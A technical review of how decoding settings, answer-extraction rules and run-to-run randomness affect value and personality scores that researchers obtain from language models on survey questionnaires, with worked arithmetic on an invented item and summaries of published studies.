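# Decoding randomness and answer extraction as sources of error in measuring language-model values

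## How a model's answer probabilities become a value score

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes the probability of every possible next fragment. Researchers give these models questionnaires, often the same ones social scientists give to people, and score the replies to learn which values a model expresses, such as how far its answers favour tradition over personal freedom. The questions often come from the World Values Survey, an international project that has asked people about their beliefs since 1981. Researchers use the results to support claims about whose opinions a model reflects and whether training has shifted those opinions.

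A model responds to a questionnaire item with probabilities rather than a ticked box, so the researcher has to decide how to convert them into an answer. *Decoding* is the procedure that turns the probabilities into text. *Answer extraction* is the rule that turns the text, or the probabilities themselves, into one of the answer options or a distribution over them. The resulting *value score* depends on both choices as well as on the model, so two teams can ask the same model the same question and report different scores without either having made a mistake.

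### From a question to probabilities

The smallest unit in a measurement of a model's values is the *item*, which is one question or scenario with its answer options. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, adapted 143 items from the World Values Survey. One asks how important family is in human life, on a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not important at all).

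Researchers can give a model the same item in more than one *prompt wording*, varying the phrasing, layout or order of the options but not the meaning. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models each moral scenario in six wordings, using three question templates with the two possible actions in either order.

The model takes in the prompt as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a raw score called a *logit* for every token that could come next. The vocabulary is large (32,000 tokens for the first Llama models). A function called *softmax* then converts the logits into probabilities. For a token $v$ with logit $z_v$,

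$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1.

Take an invented item: a statement with four options, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 4 for "strongly agree". Suppose that the model's reply always consists of a single digit, and that the logits for the four digits are these:

| Answer | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Probability |
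|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.95 | 7 | 0.35 |

The last column is the *response distribution*, the probabilities with which a model gives each answer to an item under a stated prompt and stated decoding settings. Its mean is 0.05 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.45 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 = 3.10. Its mode, or *modal answer*, is 3. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.69, so its standard deviation is 0.83. The model therefore tends to agree with the item, though it disagrees in one reply in five.

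### From probabilities to text

To write a reply, the software picks one token, appends it to the text, has the model compute fresh probabilities and picks again. The main setting that governs the pick is the *temperature*, $T$. As *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) sets out, it divides every logit before softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{v'} e^{z_{v'}/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and higher ones spread it more evenly. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. This limit is called *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely token at each step. On the invented item, greedy decoding returns 3 every time, while sampling at temperature 1 returns 4 in about 35% of replies.

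Temperature is often used with a second setting, top-p or *nucleus sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a chosen total. With that total at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, the invented item loses option 1, and its 5% is divided among the other three options. The mean rises from 3.10 to 3.21, although the model has not changed.

A *run* is one fresh answer from the same model to the same prompt with the same settings. Whether an answer is fresh depends partly on whether the model can see its earlier answers. Scherrer and colleagues cleared the model's context before each question. Libovický asked the whole questionnaire in a single conversation to study how answers relate to one another, so earlier answers became part of the prompt for later ones.

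Researchers also do not always control the settings. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes a catalogue of 205 models, 33 of which offer no temperature control. Most of these reject the parameter, and a few accept it but silently ignore it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested temperature 0.5 for all ten of its models through a commercial gateway, but the provider fixes the temperature for three of them, and the gateway does not reveal the value used. A methods section can therefore state the requested temperature accurately while the actual temperature remains unknown.

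### From text to a score

*Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sorts the usual extraction methods into three families. The one that needs the least computation looks up the *first-token probability* of each option label (the probability that the reply begins with "A", "B" and so on) without generating any text. Softmax over the valid labels alone then gives a distribution, even when those labels hold very little of the total probability because the model would most likely have begun with "I think".

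A variant scores the whole text of each option, such as "A. Strongly agree", by its perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. It then inverts each option's perplexity and rescales the results into a distribution that sums to 1. For options one token long, the variant gives the same result as the first-token method.

The remaining family lets the model write, finds the chosen option in the text and counts. Counting loses detail when runs are few. Shen and colleagues calculate that an option with a probability of 10% has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples at temperature 0.7. (Temperature does part of the damage here: at temperature 1 the chance would be 59%.)

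What is the counting supposed to estimate? Scherrer and colleagues give the most explicit answer. Their target is the total probability of *all* token sequences that express a preference for a given action. "3", "My answer is 3" and "Probably three, on balance" would all count towards option 3 of the invented item. No one can compute that sum directly, since the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length and many providers do not disclose token probabilities. So they draw $M$ replies $s_1, \dots, s_M$ at temperature 1, apply a fixed set of matching rules $g$ to each, and take the share that lands on action $a$:

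$$\hat{p}(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[g(s_i) = a]$$

They set $M$ to 10 for ambiguous scenarios and to 5 for clear-cut ones. The rules $g$ extract the answers, but a second language model can do this instead. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o grades each written reply from 1 to 6 for how well the behaviour complies with a given value, and from −2 to +2 for how far the reply endorses it.

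An *invalid answer* is an output that the rule cannot assign to any option, including a refusal unless refusal is itself an option. Scherrer and colleagues drop invalid answers, while Shen and colleagues split each one evenly across all the options. The choice affects the score. Suppose a fifth of the replies to the invented item are refusals and the rest follow the distribution in the table. Dropping the refusals gives a mean of 3.10, while splitting them gives 0.8 × 3.10 + 0.2 × 2.50 = 2.98. In *STONIC*, a protocol for profiling model values, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) record invalid answers as missing and withhold their main claims wherever fewer than 80% of the answers are valid.

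The last step combines items. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, take 242 World Values Survey items and score each model on the ten basic values of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, among them power, tradition and benevolence. For each of the ten, the score is

$$v = \sum_{q=1}^{242} w_q \sum_{a} P(a \mid q)\,\phi(a)$$

The inner sum adds up the points $\phi(a)$ for each answer $a$ to item $q$, weighted by the answer's probability. If the points are the scale numbers, the inner sum for the invented item is 3.10, as before. The weight $w_q$ is +1 if agreement counts towards the value, −1 if it counts against it, and 0 if the item has no bearing on the value. Other studies average the items instead of adding them, which changes little besides the units.

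### Random and systematic error

JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the component of measurement error that varies unpredictably across repeated measurements. It defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably. Averaging the measurements reduces random error but does not change a constant systematic error.

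Suppose a researcher estimates the invented item's mean, 3.10, by sampling at temperature 1. A single run has an error of −2.10, −1.10, −0.10 or +0.90, depending on the answer, and these errors average to zero over many runs. The average of $n$ independent runs has variance $0.69/n$, so the typical error falls from 0.83 with one run to 0.26 with ten and 0.08 with a hundred.

If the researcher uses greedy decoding, the answer is always 3 and the error stays at −0.10, even after a thousand repeats. This perfect agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy. Repetition also fails to remove the errors from nucleus sampling (+0.11) and from splitting refusals evenly (−0.12).

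Averaging over items also reduces random error. A forty-item scale with one run per item, each item as variable as the invented example, has a typical random error of about 0.13. The offset from greedy decoding cancels only to the extent that the modal answer lies above the mean on some items and below it on others. If it lies on the same side for most items, the offset carries into the final score.

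### What published studies have done

Libovický tabulated 25 published studies that used survey questions to evaluate the values of language models, and recorded how each one obtained its answers. Grouped by method, they divide as follows:

| How the study obtained answers | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities (logits) | 5 |
| The ten most probable tokens | 1 |
| Greedy decoding | 3 |
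| One sampled answer | 7 |
| Between 5 and 100 sampled answers | 8 |
| Not specified | 1 |

The entry for seven of the fifteen sampling studies is "Sampling?", and Libovický notes that studies often don't report the details of sampling. The seven studies with a single sampled answer are the most exposed to chance. On the invented item, one draw at temperature 1 differs from the most likely answer 55% of the time. In Libovický's own experiment, how closely the same model matched the same human population differed between greedy decoding and sampling.

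Methods are no more uniform in 2026. Zhang and colleagues use the full distribution over scale points. Chetvergov and colleagues set the temperature to zero, draw one answer and parse it strictly. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) leaves temperature, top-p and random seed at each provider's defaults and repeats every questionnaire five times. For the invented item, the first method gives 3.10, the second gives 3, and the third gives the average of five draws from a distribution that depends on the provider's default settings. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that few papers had examined how the method of generating survey answers affects the results.

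### What "the model's value" refers to

Whether the greedy answer of 3 contains an error depends on what the researcher wants to measure. It is the model's most probable answer, but it is 0.10 below the mean response of 3.10, which the model never gives as an answer. "The model's value on this item" could mean either. JCGM calls the resulting doubt *definitional uncertainty*, the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the limited detail in the definition of the quantity, and treats it as the minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity.

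A more detailed definition of what is being measured lowers the minimum error. Shen and colleagues define a value representation as a probability distribution over the options, which rules out reporting only the most likely answer but still allows their three families of extraction methods to produce three different distributions. Chetvergov and colleagues also include the response format and the scorer in what is being measured, a choice their data support. When they ran five scoring pipelines over the same written answers, one detected at least one value in only 53.1% of the answers, while another detected several values in 95.7%. Because the answers were identical, neither decoding nor run-to-run chance contributed to the difference.

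Decoding and extraction are thus *facets*, conditions of measurement that the researcher could have set differently, and the quantity a study reports is undefined until the study states its settings. Some published disagreements about a model's values will turn out to be about which quantity to measure. If one study reports 3 for the invented item from greedy decoding and another reports 3.10 from the full distribution, extra runs will not close the gap. A third study that reports 3.4 from ten sampled runs may not disagree with the 3.10, because chance alone quite often produces gaps of that size.

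## Variation between repeated runs of the same question

The size of the gap that chance can produce depends on the *run variance*, the variance of a model's answers across runs with the same item, prompt wording and settings. At temperature 1, each run of the invented item is one draw from the response distribution, so the run variance equals that distribution's variance, 0.69.

### The standard error of a mean

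Suppose that $n$ runs give the scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, and dividing a quantity by $n$ divides its variance by $n^2$. The variance of the average is therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\mathrm{Var}(Y_r) = \frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Its square root, $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the average of $n$ runs and the average that an endless series of runs would give. For the invented item, where $\sigma = 0.83$, the standard error is 0.26 for ten runs and 0.08 for a hundred. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many runs, and getting it down to 0.05 on this item would take 276. A researcher who doesn't know $\sigma$ in advance can estimate it from the spread of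 the runs.

Comparing two models is harder because both averages have error. If two models have the response distribution of the invented item and each answers ten times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.069 + 0.069} = 0.37$. In roughly a third of such comparisons, the averages would differ by more than 0.37 even though the models' response distributions are identical.

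Averaging over items works the same way, which is why the forty-item scale had a typical error of only 0.13. But the individual answers still vary. Two runs of the invented item give the same answer with probability $0.05^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.45^2 + 0.35^2 = 0.35$. On a second pass through forty such items, the model would change about 26 of its answers, yet the scale score would typically move by only about 0.2, because the upward and downward changes mostly cancel.

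In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found this pattern when three language models judged whether 141 replies from other models were safe. Noise between repeated ratings was a large part of the variance for single items but less than 0.5% of the variance of the overall mean. The same arithmetic applies to value scores, although this study used safety ratings.

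### What counts as an independent run

Dividing by $n$ is only justified if the answers are independent. Scherrer and colleagues met this condition by clearing the context before each question. When a model answers a whole questionnaire in one conversation, as in Libovický's study, a chance early answer stays in the prompt and can pull later answers with it. If $k$ answers in a conversation each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their mean is

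$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl[1 + (k-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Even a weak correlation of $\rho = 0.1$ raises the standard error for forty items like the invented one from 0.13 to 0.29, so the forty answers carry about as much information as eight independent ones. Adding items barely helps, since the variance cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$, which here gives a standard error of 0.26.

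The solution is to treat the whole conversation as one run. The researcher repeats the conversation from the start several times, computes a scale score for each repetition, and calculates the standard error from the spread of those scores.

Repeating a questionnaire does not remove the bias if asking all its items in one conversation shifts the average answer. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, cites work by Salecha and colleagues in which models' self-descriptions moved up to 1.2 standard deviations towards the socially desirable answer as items accumulated. A forty-item questionnaire may therefore measure something different when given in one conversation than when each item is asked in a separate one.

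### How repeatable answers are in practice

Repeatability ranged from poor to perfect across four studies from 2026. Much of that range arose because the studies compared different things.

In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, one item per request, at temperature 1. Three items, all from anxiety questionnaires, appeared twice with identical prompts. These produced 139 pairs of valid answers. Another 35 items appeared in two different questionnaires with the same response scale, so the instructions around them could differ.

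Contreras wrote 300 items about the habits of language models, such as hedging and refusing requests, and gave each item to 25 models, 30 times per model. He asked every item in a fresh conversation, again at temperature 1. He built five scales of 10 to 29 items each from the agree–disagree items, then compared the models' scale scores from runs 1–15 with those from runs 16–30.

In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of 1,000 real European Social Survey respondents. They had it answer 15 attitude questions as each person would, in three separate calls.

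*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a *Q-sort*, in which the respondent arranges statements by priority in columns with a fixed number of places. Twelve models sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7.

| Study | What the researchers compared between runs | Answers averaged per score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models on single items | 1 | Correlation 0.55; 70.5% of pairs identical |
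| Plisiecki and colleagues | 50 models on the mean of shared items | Up to 35 | Correlation 0.915 |
| Suchecki and Florès | 1,000 personas on single items | 1 | Intraclass correlation 0.825; 70.5% of pairs identical |
| Contreras | 25 models on scale scores | 150 to 435 | Correlations 0.965 to 0.994 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 140 statements within one model | 1 | At temperature 0, mean correlations from 0.473 (GPT-5.1) to 1.000 (including two Qwen3 models) |

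The *intraclass correlation* in the third row is the share of the total variance that comes from stable differences between personas. Correlations between runs behave in much the same way. If $B$ is the true variance between the things under comparison and each score averages $m$ independent answers with run variance $\sigma^2$, the expected correlation between two sets of runs is

$$r = \frac{B}{B + \sigma^2/m}$$

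The correlation therefore depends on the run variance, the spread of the models' true means, and the number of answers averaged. Suppose several models each have the invented item's run variance of 0.69, and their true means on the item have a standard deviation of 0.5. Single answers would correlate at 0.27 between runs and averages of ten at 0.78, even though the run variance is the same in both cases.

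The persona study shows how much the spread $B$ matters. On interest in politics, 92.1% of repeated answers were identical, the highest of the 15 questions, yet the intraclass correlation was the lowest, at 0.645. GPT-5-mini had answered "Quite interested" for 88.6% of all personas in the main study, so there was little stable variation between personas relative to the noise. On religiosity, only 51.9% of repeated answers were identical, but the intraclass correlation was 0.930, because the personas differed widely on that eleven-point scale and the changes between runs were small by comparison. The same model can therefore look steady or unsteady if a researcher reports only one of these statistics.

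Two studies coincidentally both found that 70.5% of answer pairs were identical, but they reported correlations of 0.55 and 0.825. The correlations can differ because they depend on the size of the changes and the spread between models or personas, which exact agreement ignores. A model that split its answers to an item 82 to 18 between two options would give identical answers in about 70.5% of pairs.

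Of Contreras's scales, the models differed most on one he calls Responsiveness, with a standard deviation of 0.66 points and a cross-run correlation of 0.991. They differed least on Deference, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points and a correlation of 0.965. From these figures, the random error in a 15-run score works out to about 0.06 points on both scales. The correlation is lower for Deference because the models' scores are closer together on it.

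Averaging explains most of the difference between the two results from Plisiecki and colleagues, but how much it helps depends on how similar the models' ranking is from item to item. If the 50 models came in the same order on every item, averaging 35 items would raise a correlation of 0.55 to 0.98. If their order on each item were unrelated to their order on the others, averaging would shrink the real differences as fast as the noise, and the correlation would stay at 0.55. The observed 0.915 suggests that the rankings on different items have a good deal in common, provided that the three anxiety items are about as noisy as the other 35.

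The Q-sort results are not directly comparable with these. Zheng and colleagues correlated the positions of 140 statements within a single model, so differences between models don't affect the result. The 140 positions aren't independent answers, because each statement placed in the top column leaves one fewer place for the rest. The independent unit is the whole sort, and each model produced ten at each temperature. A correlation of 0.473 means that two of GPT-5.1's sorts resembled each other only moderately. The average of ten sorts would be much steadier and should correlate at about 0.90 with the average of another ten.

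All these figures depend on the model staying the same between runs, which researchers cannot take for granted when they use it through a provider's interface. Suchecki and Florès checked this by comparing answers from their main study, which began on 19 October 2026, with new answers to the same prompts on 27–28 October. The answers matched in 69.9% of cases, almost the same rate as in the three-call experiment, so there was no sign that the model had changed.

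### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

In theory, greedy decoding gives the same reply on every run because the logits are identical. In the Q-sort study, however, nine of the twelve models gave varying sorts at a requested temperature of 0. GPT-3.5 Turbo's sorts had a mean correlation of 0.546 and DeepSeek-V3's 0.599. Six of the twelve models were more consistent at 0.7 than at 0, which would be odd if temperature were the only source of variation, though with ten sorts per condition, some of these differences may be due to chance.

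One cause is rounding in computer arithmetic. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each step, so the order in which numbers are added can change the sum. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and the second addition rounds to 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and then 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A language model's logits come from very long sums of this kind.

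The order of those sums can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Providers process requests from many users together, in *batches*, and the size of a batch can affect how the chips divide up a sum. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is. Different hardware can have the same effect.

Such differences are tiny, and they alter a greedy answer only when the two leading tokens are almost tied. On the invented item, the leading logits are 2.20 and 1.95, which are much too far apart for ordinary rounding to change their order. A near-tie can occur at only one point in a one-digit reply, but at hundreds of points in a reply covering 140 statements or in long written reasoning before an answer. Once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. Messing cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which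 differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine percentage points in accuracy at temperature zero. That figure is for accuracy and should not be assumed to apply to short questionnaire answers.

Suchecki and Florès left Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash out of their repeat experiment because they ran it at temperature 0 and expected near-identical answers. In the Q-sorts, the same model at the same temperature had a mean correlation between runs of 0.759. Reply length may also explain this discrepancy. Suchecki and Florès's expectation may still be right for replies of a few words, but they did not test it.

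The provider may also ignore a requested temperature of 0, as may have happened with GPT-5.1. Its stability in the Q-sorts was 0.473 at a requested temperature of 0 and 0.478 at 0.7. Suchecki and Florès state that the reasoning models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series do not support a temperature chosen by the user. If that was true of the version of GPT-5.1 in the Q-sort study, both sets of sorts ran at the provider's default temperature, and 0.473 does not measure stability under greedy decoding. The similar figures are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it, because Gemini 2.5 Flash, which does accept a temperature setting, scored 0.759 at both temperatures.

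Researchers who use temperature 0 still need to measure the variation between runs rather than assume it is zero, and a few repeats are only weak evidence of consistency. If a model gives the same answer to an item ten times, the chance of a different answer on the next run could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Consistency across many items is better evidence because rare changes have more opportunities to appear.

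### Repeatable answers can still be invalid

Variation between runs adds noise to a score, which weakens its correlation with every other measure. If a measure's repeated scores correlate at 0.55, it cannot be expected to correlate above $\sqrt{0.55} = 0.74$ with anything else. Removing the noise raises this limit, but it doesn't ensure that the score measures what the researcher intended.

Contreras tested this directly. He collected 2,500 replies from the same 25 models to everyday requests and had 151 people rate a sample of 300 for the qualities his scales were meant to capture. Although the scale scores were almost perfectly repeatable, their average correlation with the human ratings was 0.09. Noise in the ratings explains only part of this, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity was the clearest exception, at 0.40, but even that figure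 is uncertain with only 25 models. The scores also depended on question format. When Contreras measured the same tendencies with short scenarios instead of agree–disagree statements, the two sets of rankings were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07.

Zheng and colleagues draw the same distinction from their Q-sorts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sorts were almost identical across runs at temperature 0 (correlation 0.997), but the way it organised the statements was almost unrelated to how 35 human participants organised them. This is weaker evidence of invalidity, because a model may really have different priorities from the participants.

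A gap between a model's description of itself and its behaviour is harder to explain by random variation between runs. In Contreras's study, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while human raters placed it 1.92 standard deviations above the average in guardedness. Another thirty runs would give a more precise estimate of its self-description but would not remove that disagreement.

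## What sampling temperature does to a value score

Averaging more runs gives a more precise estimate of a model's mean score, but that mean depends on the temperature. On the invented item, a model with a mean of 3.10 at temperature 1 has a mean of 3.27 at 0.5 and 2.87 at 2.

### Answers one token long

Because $e^{z/T}$ equals $(e^z)^{1/T}$, dividing the logits by $T$ gives each answer $a$ a new probability that follows directly from its probability at temperature 1:

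$$P_T(a) = \frac{P(a)^{1/T}}{\sum_b P(b)^{1/T}}$$

The formula raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and divides the results by their sum. At $T = 0.5$ the power is 2. Squaring 0.05, 0.15, 0.45 and 0.35 gives 0.0025, 0.0225, 0.2025 and 0.1225, which add up to 0.35. Dividing each square by 0.35 gives the second row of this table.

| Temperature | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Mean | Run variance |
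|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 6.4% | 57.9% | 35.0% | 3.27 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 35.0% | 3.10 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 31.6% | 2.87 | 0.98 |
| Very high (limit) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.50 | 1.25 |

As the temperature drops, the mean rises and then falls. From 1 to 0.5, options 1 and 2 lose about 13 percentage points, all of which go to option 3, so the mean rises. It peaks at 3.29 near a temperature of 0.4. Below that, few low answers remain, and option 3 gains mostly from option 4, which lowers the mean to 3.00.

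Calculus gives the direction for any item. Write $\beta$ for $1/T$, so that cooling increases $\beta$. Differentiating the mean score gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]}{d\beta} = \mathrm{Cov}(\phi, z)$$

where $\phi$ is the number of points for an answer, $z$ is its logit at temperature 1, and the covariance uses the response distribution at the current temperature. Cooling raises the score if the answers worth more points tend to have higher logits. On the invented item the covariance is +0.33 at temperature 1. Near zero it is negative, because options 3 and 4 then hold almost all the probability and option 4 has more points but a lower logit. Two items on the same scale can therefore move in opposite directions when the temperature changes, and the scale score may hide both movements.

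Changing the temperature does not change how the options rank by probability. If option 3 is more likely than option 4 at one temperature, it is more likely at every other temperature, so the modal answer to the invented item is always 3.

Lowering the temperature also reduces noise. With ten runs, going from 1 to 0.5 cuts the standard error from 0.26 to 0.19. But if the researcher wants the mean at temperature 1, the lower setting adds a systematic error of 0.17. For this item, 0.5 gives a smaller typical error than 1 with up to ten runs, but a larger one with eleven or more.

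### Rare answers

Suppose an item has two options, and the model gives one of them a probability of 10% at temperature 1. The odds of that answer are 1 to 9. At temperature 0.7 the odds become $(1/9)^{1/0.7}$, or about 1 to 23, which is a probability of 4.2%. The chance that five samples all miss it is

$$(1 - 0.042)^5 \approx 0.81$$

which is the 81% that Shen and colleagues calculated. To have a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, a researcher needs 29 samples at temperature 1 and 71 at 0.7.

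The size of the drop depends on how the other 90% is distributed. If three other options had 30% each, the rare answer would fall only to 6.5%. If nine others had 10% each, it would stay at 10%.

The same formula also works in reverse, so raising the odds at temperature 0.7 to the power 0.7 recovers the odds at temperature 1. A researcher can therefore compare two studies at the same temperature without rerunning either. This only works for one-token answers drawn without truncation, and it can't restore an answer that never appeared in the sample, because zero raised to any positive power is zero.

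### Longer replies

When a model writes several sentences before choosing, the software applies the temperature at every token. Many different texts can lead to the same choice, so the formula holds for each token but not for the final answer.

A model might open its reply to an agree–disagree item in one of three ways. It begins with tradition in 40% of replies and then always agrees. It begins with freedom in 30% and fairness in 30%, and then always disagrees. At temperature 1, it therefore disagrees 60% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities of the openings to 47%, 26.5% and 26.5%, so disagreement falls to 53%. Applying the temperature formula directly to the final answers would instead predict 69% disagreement. Below a temperature of about 0.4, agreement becomes the more common answer. Temperature can thus change the most common answer of a model that reasons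 in writing, which it cannot do for a one-token answer.

### Top-p and top-k

*Top-k* sampling draws from only the $k$ most probable tokens, whereas top-p limits the total probability of the tokens in the draw. With $k = 2$ at temperature 1, only options 3 and 4 of the invented item remain, and its mean rises from 3.10 to 3.44.

Top-p interacts with temperature because the number of tokens it keeps depends on how flat the distribution is. If the software applies temperature first and then a top-p of 0.9, only options 3 and 4 remain at temperature 0.5, and the mean is 3.38. At temperature 1, the mean is 3.21, as before. At temperature 2, all four options remain and the mean is 2.87, the same as without truncation. Truncation therefore widens the gap between the means at temperatures 0.5 and 2 from 0.40 to 0.51 points.

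Providers can change these settings during a study. According to Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the company lowered its default top-p from 0.999 to 0.99 for all models in 2025, to improve answer quality and reduce errors when models use tools. If one answer to a two-option item has a probability of 0.5%, a model would occasionally give that answer under the old default but never under the new one. A researcher who had left top-p unset would stop getting that answer without having changed any code.

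### Evidence on average scores

The widest temperature sweep tested personality, which is scored the same way as values. In *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models*, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou (2025) gave six small models a 60-item questionnaire at 21 temperatures from 0 to 2. As temperature rose, neuroticism scores fell (a correlation of −0.59) and extraversion scores rose (0.50). Agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness showed no significant trend.

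Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou draw a parallel with research on people that links creativity to extraversion and low neuroticism. A simpler explanation may be that high temperatures flatten the distribution of answers, which pulls the average on a five-point item towards 3. A neuroticism score that starts above 3 will then fall, and an extraversion score that starts below 3 will rise, without any psychological change.

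The study is also weak evidence about any single model. It collected one answer per item at each temperature, so each model's score on a trait is based on only 12 answers. If answers to those items varied as much as answers to the invented item, the typical random error in a score would be 0.24 points. The trend analysis pooled all six models, so opposite trends in different models could have cancelled out. The responses were fairly steady up to a temperature of about 0.5 and erratic above that.

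Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), whose *EMNLP* paper presents a framework for profiling models that play teachers, found that scores changed much less with temperature. They gave 14 models two personality questionnaires at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Most trait scores barely changed, and only a few social traits, such as extroversion and humour, varied moderately.

However, their scoring would have hidden much of any effect of temperature. They asked each item ten times, kept the most common answer, averaged those answers over the items of a trait and rounded to the nearest half point. Since temperature doesn't change the modal answer to a one-token item, the mean answer could shift a good deal without changing the score. Rounding also distorts the size of changes. It erases a change from 2.80 to 3.20 but turns a change from 3.24 to 3.26 into half a point. Some of the movement they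 found may be due to chance. In ten draws from the invented item at temperature 1, option 4 comes up more often than option 3 about 30% of the time.

The other tests by Jiang and colleagues don't have this problem. In one, the models answered 88 moral dilemmas from teaching in their own words, and nine experts assigned each answer to one of three stages of moral development. Temperature again made little difference, but language made a large difference for some models. At temperature 0, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1.97 in English and 2.92 in Chinese. The effect of temperature was less uniform when the models were told to play bad teachers, such as lazy or offensive ones. As the temperature rose, the rate of harmful replies fell in some models and fluctuated in a few.

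The two studies disagree less than their summaries suggest, because one covered temperatures up to 2 and scored single answers, while the other stopped at 1 and scored modal answers. Neither rules out a shift in the mean as large as the one in the invented example, which was 0.17 points between temperatures 0.5 and 1.

### Evidence on rankings

A ranking can stay the same even if every score in it changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, compare 15 countries in pairs on six questions, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. The model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice. A country gained a point for each win and lost one for each defeat.

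The researchers compared the country rankings at five lower temperatures with those at temperature 1. From 0.2 to 0.8, the average rank correlation was at least 0.992, and countries moved by about a fifth of a position on average. At temperature 0, the correlation was 0.976 and the average move was about half a position. Of 150 tests for a difference in the choices themselves, 8 were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce seven or eight.

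The larger drift at temperature 0 has at least two possible causes. One is that Trhlik and colleagues asked each question once at that setting and 20 times at the others. Another is that temperature 0 turns narrow preferences into complete ones. A country that wins 55% of its contests against each of eight rivals and 5% against each of the other six has an expected score of $8 \times 0.1 - 6 \times 0.9 = -4.6$ at temperature 1. If each contest goes entirely to the favourite, its score rises to $8 - 6 = +2$, so it can climb the ranking even though no preference has reversed.

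These results suggest that temperature has little influence on this kind of ranking, but they come from one model, and high rank correlations reveal little about the size of its preferences. Changing the task around the question, for instance from a news article to a video script, lowered the average correlation to 0.924 on the four subjective questions.

### Evidence on the spread of answers

Researchers who use models to simulate survey respondents often want more varied answers. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found that raising the temperature didn't produce them. Without information about the person to simulate, a model's answers stayed concentrated on a few options at every temperature. On a six-item questionnaire about the drive to find the best option, 60% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers were the midpoint and none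 were 2 or 4.

They measured spread by *entropy*, which for five options ranges from 0 bits when all answers are identical to 2.32 bits when all options are equally common. The model's answers averaged 1.24 bits and real respondents' answers averaged 2.20. Showing the model a real person's answers to a different questionnaire raised its average to 2.01 bits with no change in temperature.

The formula predicts concentrated answers when the gaps between logits are large. If one option has 99.9% of the probability and four others share the rest equally, the leading option still has 98% at temperature 1.5.

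*Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with one exception. Six models rated from 1 to 6 how strongly a person from the United States, Mexico or Chile would express various emotions, with 190 samples per prompt. The researchers converted entropy into an effective number of options, which is the number of equally common options that would give the same entropy. People used about five and the models about three. A higher temperature changed the models' number by less than half an option in most cases, but added 3.4 for Qwen 3 32B answering as an American.

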